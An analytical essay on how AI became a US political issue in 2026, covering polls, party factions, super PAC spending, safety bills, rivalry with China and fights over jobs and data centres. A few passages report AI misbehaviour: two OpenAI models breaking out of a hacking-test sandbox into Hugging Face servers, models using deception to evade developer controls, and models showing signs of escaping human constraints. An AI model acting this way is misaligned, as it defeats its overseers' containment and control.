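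Much of the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI may have little to do with AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51% of voters wanted Democrats to win the House and 39% wanted Republicans to. That 12-point gap is nearly as large, so the lead on AI looks like general goodwill towards Democrats, or general dislike of Republicans. If Democrats owned the issue, their lead would look more like the 24 points they had on health care.

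Many people had no view of the parties on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% gave no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. In the Navigator survey, 44% trusted neither party or were unsure, more than twice the share on immigration. That is reasonable, because neither party had offered voters a clear position. Trump wanted to expand AI as fast as possible, while other Republicans were more cautious, and Rothschild describes Democrats as stressing the urgency of the issue without agreeing on what to do about it. Voters may begin to follow party cues once one party settles on a position. Both parties have an incentive to do so, because 71% of voters in the Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI.

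### How leaders divide

Kyle Saunders, the political scientist who argues that voters sorted themselves into parties, mapped the disagreement among leaders in May 2026. One line on his map separates the parties, and a second line, at right angles to it, separates people who favour AI from people who oppose it. As Saunders places them, the four corners hold:

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
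| Democrats and their allies | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders; the antitrust lawyer Lina Khan; labour unions | The investor Reid Hoffman; California's governor Gavin Newsom; the New York legislator Alex Bores |
| Republicans and their allies | Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn; the broadcaster Steve Bannon | Vice President JD Vance; the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel; Trump's AI adviser David Sacks |

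On this map, AI cuts across party lines. Opponents in the two parties use similar language about corporate power and lost jobs but want different remedies. Khan challenged mergers, for example, while Hawley wants to change the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits.

Saunders's map has no separate place for views on catastrophic risk. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want strict rules on its most dangerous forms, or dislike AI intensely without ever thinking about extinction. Saunders puts Bores with the supporters of AI because of a bill to share its profits, but Bores also co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which deals with catastrophic risk, and industry donors spent millions to keep him out of Congress. Newsom vetoed one bill on catastrophic risk and signed another.

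Saunders has also argued since January 2026 that AI will activate existing divisions instead of creating new ones, and will sort into party politics as trade and immigration did. This seems to contradict a map on which AI splits both parties. The economist Arnold Kling objected to the map on the grounds that AI would create no new division. In his view, AI matters only to college-educated Democrats, who will add hostility to AI to the causes they already share, such as opposition to Trump and to immigration enforcement.

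Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, accepts most of this but says he and Kling are describing different groups. AI is a new split among donors, staff and politicians that crosses party lines, but among ordinary voters it is a low priority that existing coalitions absorb. Alan Ware made a similar distinction between leaders and the public in his critique of Schattschneider.

Saunders admits that a theory with two levels can fit almost any outcome, so he names two events that could spread the split to voters: a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, and a wider revolt against data centres. If either happens and voters still don't divide over AI within an election or two, he will conclude that the split was only ever a quarrel among donors.

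Opinion of AI in general seems to follow party, at least partly because people associate AI with figures such as Elon Musk. According to Saunders, about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably in the spring and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans were evenly split at 33% each. But the gap between the parties nearly disappears when people are asked about losing control of AI, which suggests that voters haven't yet connected their party's feelings about the industry with the specialists' question about control.

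Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, offers a more detailed account for the Higher Ground Institute, with six groups instead of four:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law in place of state rules.
- The AI Safety faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules that both parties support.
- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.
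- MAGA Populists distrust large technology companies from the right, and many of them oppose data centres.
- The AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills rather than on campaigns.

Trackers of campaign money group the AI Safety faction and the AI Populists together as "pro-safety", but their strategies conflict. The AI Safety faction needs Republican votes and loses if its cause becomes a Democratic one, while the AI Populists are trying to make opposition to the industry a Democratic cause. If they succeed, there could be more opposition to AI companies but less agreement about the risk of catastrophe, because Republicans would have a reason to defend the companies. Schattschneider's flank attack can therefore come from an ally with a more popular argument, who can shift the line of conflict as effectively as an enemy.

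So far, AI has not divided Congress much along party lines. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement within each party, which Saunders's map shows, and politicians risk less by making statements than by voting. But if AI is becoming a party issue in Congress, it is starting with data centres.

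### Campaign money and the midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first in which AI money played a large part. Most of it went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from the AI Safety and AI Populist groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

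Leading the Future, the main network favoring light regulation, received $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its chief opponent, Public First, is backed by the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. Both networks run one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither was trying to help either party over the other.

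Leading the Future and Public First fought their largest battle within one party, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have decided which Democrat won, but the district would have chosen a supporter of safety rules either way.

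The two networks' television and digital advertising largely avoided AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, so voters who saw it would often not have known what the fight was about. The networks also avoided close contests between the parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Two AI Populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, did attack candidates over AI. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, also quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

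Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost. The best-known race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

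The AI Populists appear to have done best. By Gage's count, all 11 candidates their two groups targeted lost. That counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. In a year this good for Democrats, a group could get a nearly perfect record by picking vulnerable Republicans. If each of the nine had an independent 80% chance of losing without the groups' spending, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The real probability is higher, because a national swing makes candidates of the same party more likely to lose together.

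Public First's results are more informative, because it backed candidates in both parties who were open to safety rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won with support from Leading the Future, while the Republican Scott Singer lost with support from Public First. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which side of the AI dispute funded their support.

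In *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, Grossmann (2026) found that Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. If candidates' positions on AI had moved many votes, more politicians should have done so. But AI could still have contributed to the swing if a national dislike of it hurt all Republicans equally.

Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time Newsweek published its scorecard, 13 were AI boosters. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the defeated ones would be too, so this count alone can't show that voters punished support for AI. That would require comparing how often boosters and other Republicans lost in similar seats, which depends on the share of boosters among the Republicans who won.

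Surveys of voters also seem to conflict. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who said that AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Both results can be true, because a voter can call several things a major factor but apparently had to pick one in Cygnal's survey. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. The election therefore gave Democrats an audience for attacks on the industry, but very little information about whether voters want the controls that specialists asked for.

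### What the sponsors of bills have in common

Legislation began in the states. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm from their most powerful models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Later bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, relied less on liability and more on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in 2025 and require large developers to publish how they assess and limit the most serious risks.

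The main sponsors, Scott Wiener in California and Bores and Andrew Gounardes in New York, were Democrats. That shows little about Republicans, because Democrats control both legislatures and almost any important law there has a Democratic sponsor. The fight over SB 1047 was also largely among Democrats, and a Democratic governor vetoed the bill.

The catastrophe provisions survived in weaker form. California's law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. As FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, both states also count it as a safety incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. There would be no reason to include this in an ordinary transparency law. But requiring developers to tell the public about a danger demands less of them than holding them liable for it or making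 them stop.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan first drafted the Great American AI Act, which ran to nearly 300 pages. It included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for advanced AI, but thought its preemption would do more harm than the rest did good. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and overridden new state laws on those subjects.

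The industry's warnings in September briefly brought the parties closer. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. But by 17 September, House leaders had not brought to the floor any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills often stall at this stage, so the delay is not a sign of displacement.

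By December there were three new proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Audits and risk assessments; power to suspend a model; overrides some new state laws |
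| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent testing; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; limits on the pace of development |

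The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts go further than the July bill, but Republicans made up half of that bill's sponsors and only one Republican is sponsoring any of the three new bills. One plausible reason is preemption. The July bill offered a single national rulebook to Republicans and to companies worried about fifty different sets of rules, and the new bills drop it. Another is the election, since Democrats are about to control Congress and have less need to compromise. The list of sponsors may also be incomplete, because the SAFE AI Act is only a draft and Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. A handful of names is weak evidence of a party split, but a drop in Republican sponsors would be expected if a split were starting.

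Trump has called the warnings about advanced AI a hoax, but his administration is enforcing some of what the people who issued them wanted. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among its officials after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at attacking computer systems. In June, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit models for government review. By December, the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect putting the administration's current approach into law. Republican voters who follow Trump could therefore end up on either side of the issue.

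The federal bills still address the original demand, made in the 2023 open letter, that laboratories pause training. The July bill already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the technology policy publication Policy Gradients. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development, would let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. It would also require people to keep overseeing AI research that AI systems carry out. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

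No such limit can become law with Democratic votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers.

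## Does rivalry with China override concern about catastrophe?

In his 1957 address, Schattschneider suggested that nationalism was the most divisive force in the world, and concluded that it "conditions profoundly the development of all other conflicts". A month later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American politicians were soon debating schools and science budgets as part of a race with Moscow. If he was right, rivalry with China should be especially likely to displace concern about AI catastrophe.

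The evidence is mixed. Americans seem less willing to slow AI development when doing so might mean falling behind another country. But keeping AI under human control is highly important to far more of them than competing with China is.

### How a race moves the dividing line

The specialists' dispute set the companies that build advanced AI against everyone who would suffer if it went wrong. Describing AI as a race with China divides Schattschneider's circle differently, with Americans on one side and the Chinese on the other. This puts an American who fears AI on the same side as the executive who builds it. A demand that American companies slow down then looks like help for China, and the speed that critics originally complained about looks like a national asset.

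When AI development is described as a race with China, people argue about who will have a system first instead of how likely it is to escape control and who should decide whether to build it. A politician who describes it this way doesn't have to dispute the specialists' forecasts, because the race is a reason to continue even if the danger is real.

National loyalty could in principle damage a popular cause more than party loyalty does. In the example of the 100 voters, support for caution fell from 65 to 60 when the parties took opposite sides and a third of the voters who disagreed with their own party adopted its position. If both parties had instead backed speed in the name of beating a foreign rival, all 65 cautious voters would have disagreed with their party. If a third of them had switched, support for caution would have fallen to about 43.

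### The Politico poll

In an online poll from 13 to 15 September 2026, *Politico* asked 2,064 adults about both the danger of catastrophe and the race with China. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the campaign network Anthropic backs, ran the poll.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *Politico* as saying that 63% of people in the poll saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's more detailed figures add up to the same total, with 17% calling this outcome almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "A real possibility" therefore includes people who saw only a moderate risk.

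One question about speed, as Anadolu describes it, did not mention other countries. Respondents could say that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds how many voters on each side wanted to continue:

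| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

*Politico* also asked whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk. Goddard reports that respondents were split, and that many, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China. His summary doesn't give percentages. But a pause was ahead by 17 points when the question didn't mention other countries, so mentioning the possibility of falling behind appears to have removed much of that margin.

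Slowing down is milder than pausing, so it should have been more popular if people had reacted only to how drastic the step was. The comparison is still loose, because the alternative to caution also changed, from the benefits of AI to the country's position in the world.

Trump's voters were close to evenly divided before anyone mentioned a race. They preferred a pause by four points, but that lead has a margin of error of about seven points if about 650 of the respondents had voted for him. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points.

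Voters who hesitate to slow down seem to have different priorities rather than deny the danger, as Schattschneider would have expected. Solution aversion, the habit of doubting a problem because the remedy is unwelcome, would lead Trump's voters to dismiss a risk whose remedy might help China. Yet 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction. Among all respondents, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

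### Priorities without a trade-off

The AP-NORC poll, taken less than two weeks later, asked people to rate several aims separately, and they rated competing with China well below human control of AI. About eight in ten said human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation and, according to Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

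The two polls can both be right. A person may care only moderately about beating China and still refuse to give up a lead that the country already has. People rating each concern separately also don't have to choose between them, whereas the *Politico* question gave caution a downside. Other downsides deter people much less, judging by the 86% in the Quinnipiac poll who accepted slower development for the sake of safety standards.

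Labow reports that AP-NORC also found similar shares of Democrats and Republicans giving human control a high priority, but that their views diverged on competition with other countries. The parties also differed on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. Through rivalry with China, party loyalty could therefore come to decide people's views on the issue. A Republican could still believe in the risk while accepting that his party is right to put competition with China first.

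Comparing differently worded questions can't show how much mentioning China matters. An experiment could show this by asking a random half of a sample whether to slow down, and the other half whether to slow down even if China took the lead. With as many people as *Politico* surveyed, a difference of more than about four points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experiment could also tell a further group that China had agreed to slow down too. If mentioning a Chinese lead reduced support but the agreement restored it, the worry would be about slowing down alone, and advocates could answer it with a treaty.

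Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment did not describe AI as a race, but their survey gives some reason to think that the Chinese and American publics would accept limits on AI. Average support for regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Who calls it a race

Trump answered the industry's warnings in September by arguing that the United States had to beat China, as Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports. Before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took the post as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails.

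Trump's ratings on AI worsened despite the argument about a race with China. According to an analysis by CNN's Harry Enten, reported by Raw Story, disapproval of Trump's handling of AI exceeded approval by about 25 points in March and by 34 points in mid-September. Among independents the gap was 61 points. These ratings also reflect anger about data centres and jobs, so they are a poor measure of opinion on the race argument alone.

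Democrats and Republicans were both talking about an AI race with China well before the warnings of 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the politics of AI rules, gives several examples. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". President Biden had said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, though he also called for safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI.

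The Biden administration seems to have been even more preoccupied with China in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a news column based on an interview with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The columnists recalled that every background conversation with the president's top aides came back to China. The aides mentioned ethics, misinformation and job losses, but by the columnists' account they calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead.

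Industry campaigners used the same argument. When the super PAC network Leading the Future started in 2025, it said it would oppose policies that helped China overtake the United States in AI. Some of the industry has since changed its position. In September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow down together. Trump was then defending the race even though several leaders of the companies in it wanted to slow down, so the argument is hard to dismiss as an industry tactic.

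Accusations of copying make China seem more like a rival that cheats. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique called distillation. People who believe this will find it easier to see American developers as victims of a foreign rival than as a danger to the public.

The accusation that Chinese companies advance by copying American models also weakens the case for speed. If they do, every American advance helps them too, and a slowdown in the United States would slow them as well. How much depends on the share of their progress that comes from copying, and people who make the accusation have reason to estimate that share as high.

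### Chip controls

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe also invoke the rivalry, because it helps them argue for limiting chip sales to China. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by American companies. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 Amodei argued that enforcing these controls was essential to keeping democracies ahead.

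Chip controls are connected to safety because a country with a lead has time to be careful. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend six months testing a new model and still release it before a Chinese company caught up. With a three-month lead, the same tests would put them three months behind. Chip controls also appeal to people whom other safety measures do not. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Republican support exceeded Democratic support by more for chip controls than for any other policy.

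This bundling carries a risk for the advocates who do it. To win votes for chip controls, they have to argue that it would be terrible for China to develop advanced AI first, and Trump gives the same reason for refusing to slow down. A lead over China also helps only if somebody uses it to proceed more cautiously, and a company that is nine months ahead may prefer to extend its lead to twelve.

So far, federal law reflects the part of the programme that suits the rivalry with China. The US government has imposed chip controls, but no federal law limits how powerful an AI system an American company may build. This looks like the fourth sign of displacement, but the order of events counts against it. The government imposed the controls mainly for military reasons, several months before the first open letter about pausing AI, so they can't have replaced a demand that hardly anyone in politics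 had yet heard.

Other interests have weakened chip controls despite the rivalry with China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a president who put winning the race above everything else would probably not have allowed them.

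### The case for taking the race seriously

Rivalry with China may be quite relevant to the original question, unlike the competitors in a flank attack as Schattschneider described them. Concern about catastrophe includes concern about misuse, and a hostile government could use advanced AI to design weapons or cripple another country's power grid. The risk of losing control of the most dangerous systems could also rise if the less careful country reaches them first. Someone who told *Politico* that it was unacceptable to fall behind may therefore have been thinking about catastrophe.

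That defence assumes that China would press ahead if America slowed down. *The three main doctrines* quotes an argument that the story of a race between the two countries began as a fiction and largely remains one, promoted mostly in the West. On this view, the real race to build human-level AI is among companies based mainly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. That qualification matters because a government racing in secret would look the same from outside. The paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

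A simple game shows how the fear of losing control could change the rivalry. Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race, and each outcome has an invented score from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome for one country | If the winner can control what it builds | If the winner may lose control of it |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other slows | 4 | 2 |
| Both slow | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
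| It slows and the other races | 0 | 0 |

If the winner can control what it builds, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. An agreement to slow down would need inspections and penalties, because each side would gain by cheating.

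If the winner may lose control, a country does best to slow down when the other does, because slowing is then worth 3 and racing is worth 2. If the other races, slowing is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Suppose a country thinks the other will slow down with probability p. Slowing is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so slowing is better when p is more than one half. Each side therefore has to think the other is more likely than not to slow down, but doesn't have to trust it completely.

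The real choice is harder, because governments disagree about which situation they are in, and neither can easily see how fast the other's laboratories are progressing. But fear of a rival doesn't have to override fear of catastrophe. If both governments fear catastrophe, and each knows that the other does, they have a reason to agree.

Amodei's September essay tried to address both rivalry with China and the risk of catastrophe. In the passages Ferguson (2026) quotes in *AIpocalypse Now*, Amodei asks companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards, and asks for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Ferguson, a historian, is unimpressed, and writes that the chance of rational decisions usually drops to zero once everyone begins talking about an issue. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a partial counterexample, because Washington and Moscow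 agreed on it at the height of their rivalry and after years of public alarm, although it did not stop the arms race.

### What China says about losing control

The chance of an agreement depends partly on whether Chinese leaders share the fear. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times reports that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Ten days earlier, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers were attracting attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

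*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. In an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", 青原 added, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

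The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. It follows passages on deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI. Most of the rest concerns slow negotiations and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay supports firm safety limits but also room for companies to experiment. As jacquesthibs notes, it does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

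The essay also blames the rivalry on other countries, which it does not name. It accuses them of treating AI as a security matter, splitting the supply chain with repeated export controls and shutting out poorer nations. It says this has made it hard to cooperate on military AI or assess risks jointly. In this account, the chip controls that some American safety advocates support are an obstacle to safety. The complaint suits China because it wants the chips, but it could still be true. On 27 November the journal's website republished the essay's first part as 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept the warning about human survival but left out the complaint about export controls.

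*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a July commentary on the same website, discusses an accident disclosed by OpenAI. Two of the company's models, while taking a test of hacking skills, broke out of their isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The commentary takes the danger seriously and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control. It presents the incident as an example of what happens when the United States leaves AI to the market, and also faults Europe for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers.

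National rivalry can draw attention to the risk of catastrophe as well as away from it. American politicians who want faster AI development tend to play down the danger because caution might help China. Chinese official writers can play it up because the most alarming accidents have happened in American laboratories, though they would have less reason to do so if a Chinese model escaped.

Chinese companies may not share the fear that the essay describes. jacquesthibs has the impression that they increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to train itself entirely, which is close to what American specialists mean when they warn of an intelligence explosion.

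### What the two governments agreed

During Xi's September visit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had discussed safeguards even while Trump was rejecting them in public. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, at the end of the visit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI posed a shared risk to the two countries but competition between them loomed large.

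They met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the one specific point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

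The open letter of 2023 and Amodei's essay asked for limits on how fast AI is developed, but none of these steps limits either country's pace. An incident channel would help after something had gone wrong. But Trump's voters have now heard him promise guardrails together with China, after he had given China as the reason for refusing them. If they follow his cues, more of them should accept a slowdown in the next polls, at least if China joins it.

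## Have jobs and data centres become the main fight over AI?

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have become the AI issue that Americans vote on directly. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about them and voted against the industry on 40. Far more Americans see a high risk of AI eliminating jobs than of it causing human extinction, but worry about jobs has so far led to bills and reports rather than a fight between two clear sides.

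The two disputes also divide people differently. A fight over jobs sets workers against employers and the investors who profit when software replaces staff, while a fight over a data centre sets nearby residents against the company that wants to build it. An electrician may fear that AI will take his daughter's office job and still want the data centre, because wiring it pays his wages. The building-trades unions have generally supported construction for that reason. A movement against data centres could therefore split the coalition that a movement for workers needs.

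### Who people expect to win and lose

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who will gain and who will lose from AI. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers rather than by traits such as age or income, and found four types of belief.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes the most hopeful and most worried views of how AI will affect workers and consumers. The most hopeful people expect AI to help workers do their jobs, and businesses to pass on the savings in lower prices. They favour help for workers who have to adapt, such as retraining. The most worried expect companies to replace staff to save money, and consumers to suffer too. They would rather delay or stop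 the job losses, for instance by banning some automated systems.

Borwein and colleagues conclude that these beliefs already line up with political preferences and divide voters by party, so politicians could easily exploit them. That would be absorption, with AI entering the older quarrel between the parties through jobs. But a single survey can't show whether party or belief came first. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no dataset yet follows these attitudes over time. The foundation is paying Magistro to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, which will show whether the party gap is growing.

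Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite observation, that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, although earlier technologies often caused political conflict. They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Both views can be true if people's beliefs about AI tend to align with their party but are too weak to change how anyone votes.

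Saunders argues that Democrats might come to feel more strongly about AI because a college degree is central to how many of them see themselves, and AI threatens to make it worth less. Republicans, by contrast, mostly argue about who pays for data centres, which leaves more room for a deal. Saunders concedes, though, that older Democrats are driving the party's hostility to AI, while younger ones with degrees, whose jobs are arguably the most exposed, are slightly more favourable to it.

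None of this measures what people would give up for safety, but a conjoint experiment could. In the one reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed changes in jobs against changes in prices. If a similar experiment also varied the risk of a catastrophe, researchers could estimate how many jobs people would give up for a given reduction in that risk.

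People who want to delay job losses might well support a pause in AI development, so they can ally for a while with people who want a pause for other reasons. Their interests diverge once somebody offers a narrower remedy. For example, a law requiring a human driver in every truck would satisfy a truck driver worried about losing work, but it wouldn't restrict what AI laboratories build.

### What the jobs proposals cover

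Most proposals about AI and work don't address catastrophic risk. In October 2025, the Democratic staff of the Senate labour committee, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Their report recommended a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of company profits for employees. These measures concern who gets the money from automation, and a company could comply with all of them and still build a system it couldn't control.

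Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, proposed a more modest response to job losses. His AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced with the Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, but would not provide income to displaced workers. Five weeks earlier, however, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them. The programme would test for dangers including loss of control.

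Unions have concentrated on the workplace. In the AI agenda it published in October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, stressed collective bargaining, training and limits on employers' harmful uses of AI. California's unions backed a bill that year to stop employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Two teachers' organisations, the AFT and the AAUP, help fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups Gage classes as AI Populist.

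These omissions are not displacement, because unions exist to protect people at work and a bill about layoff statistics has no reason to cover bioweapons. A politician can pursue both subjects at once, as Hawley did with his two bills. But separate bills carry a risk, because Congress could pass the easier one on counting layoffs, tell voters it had acted on AI, and leave the other in committee.

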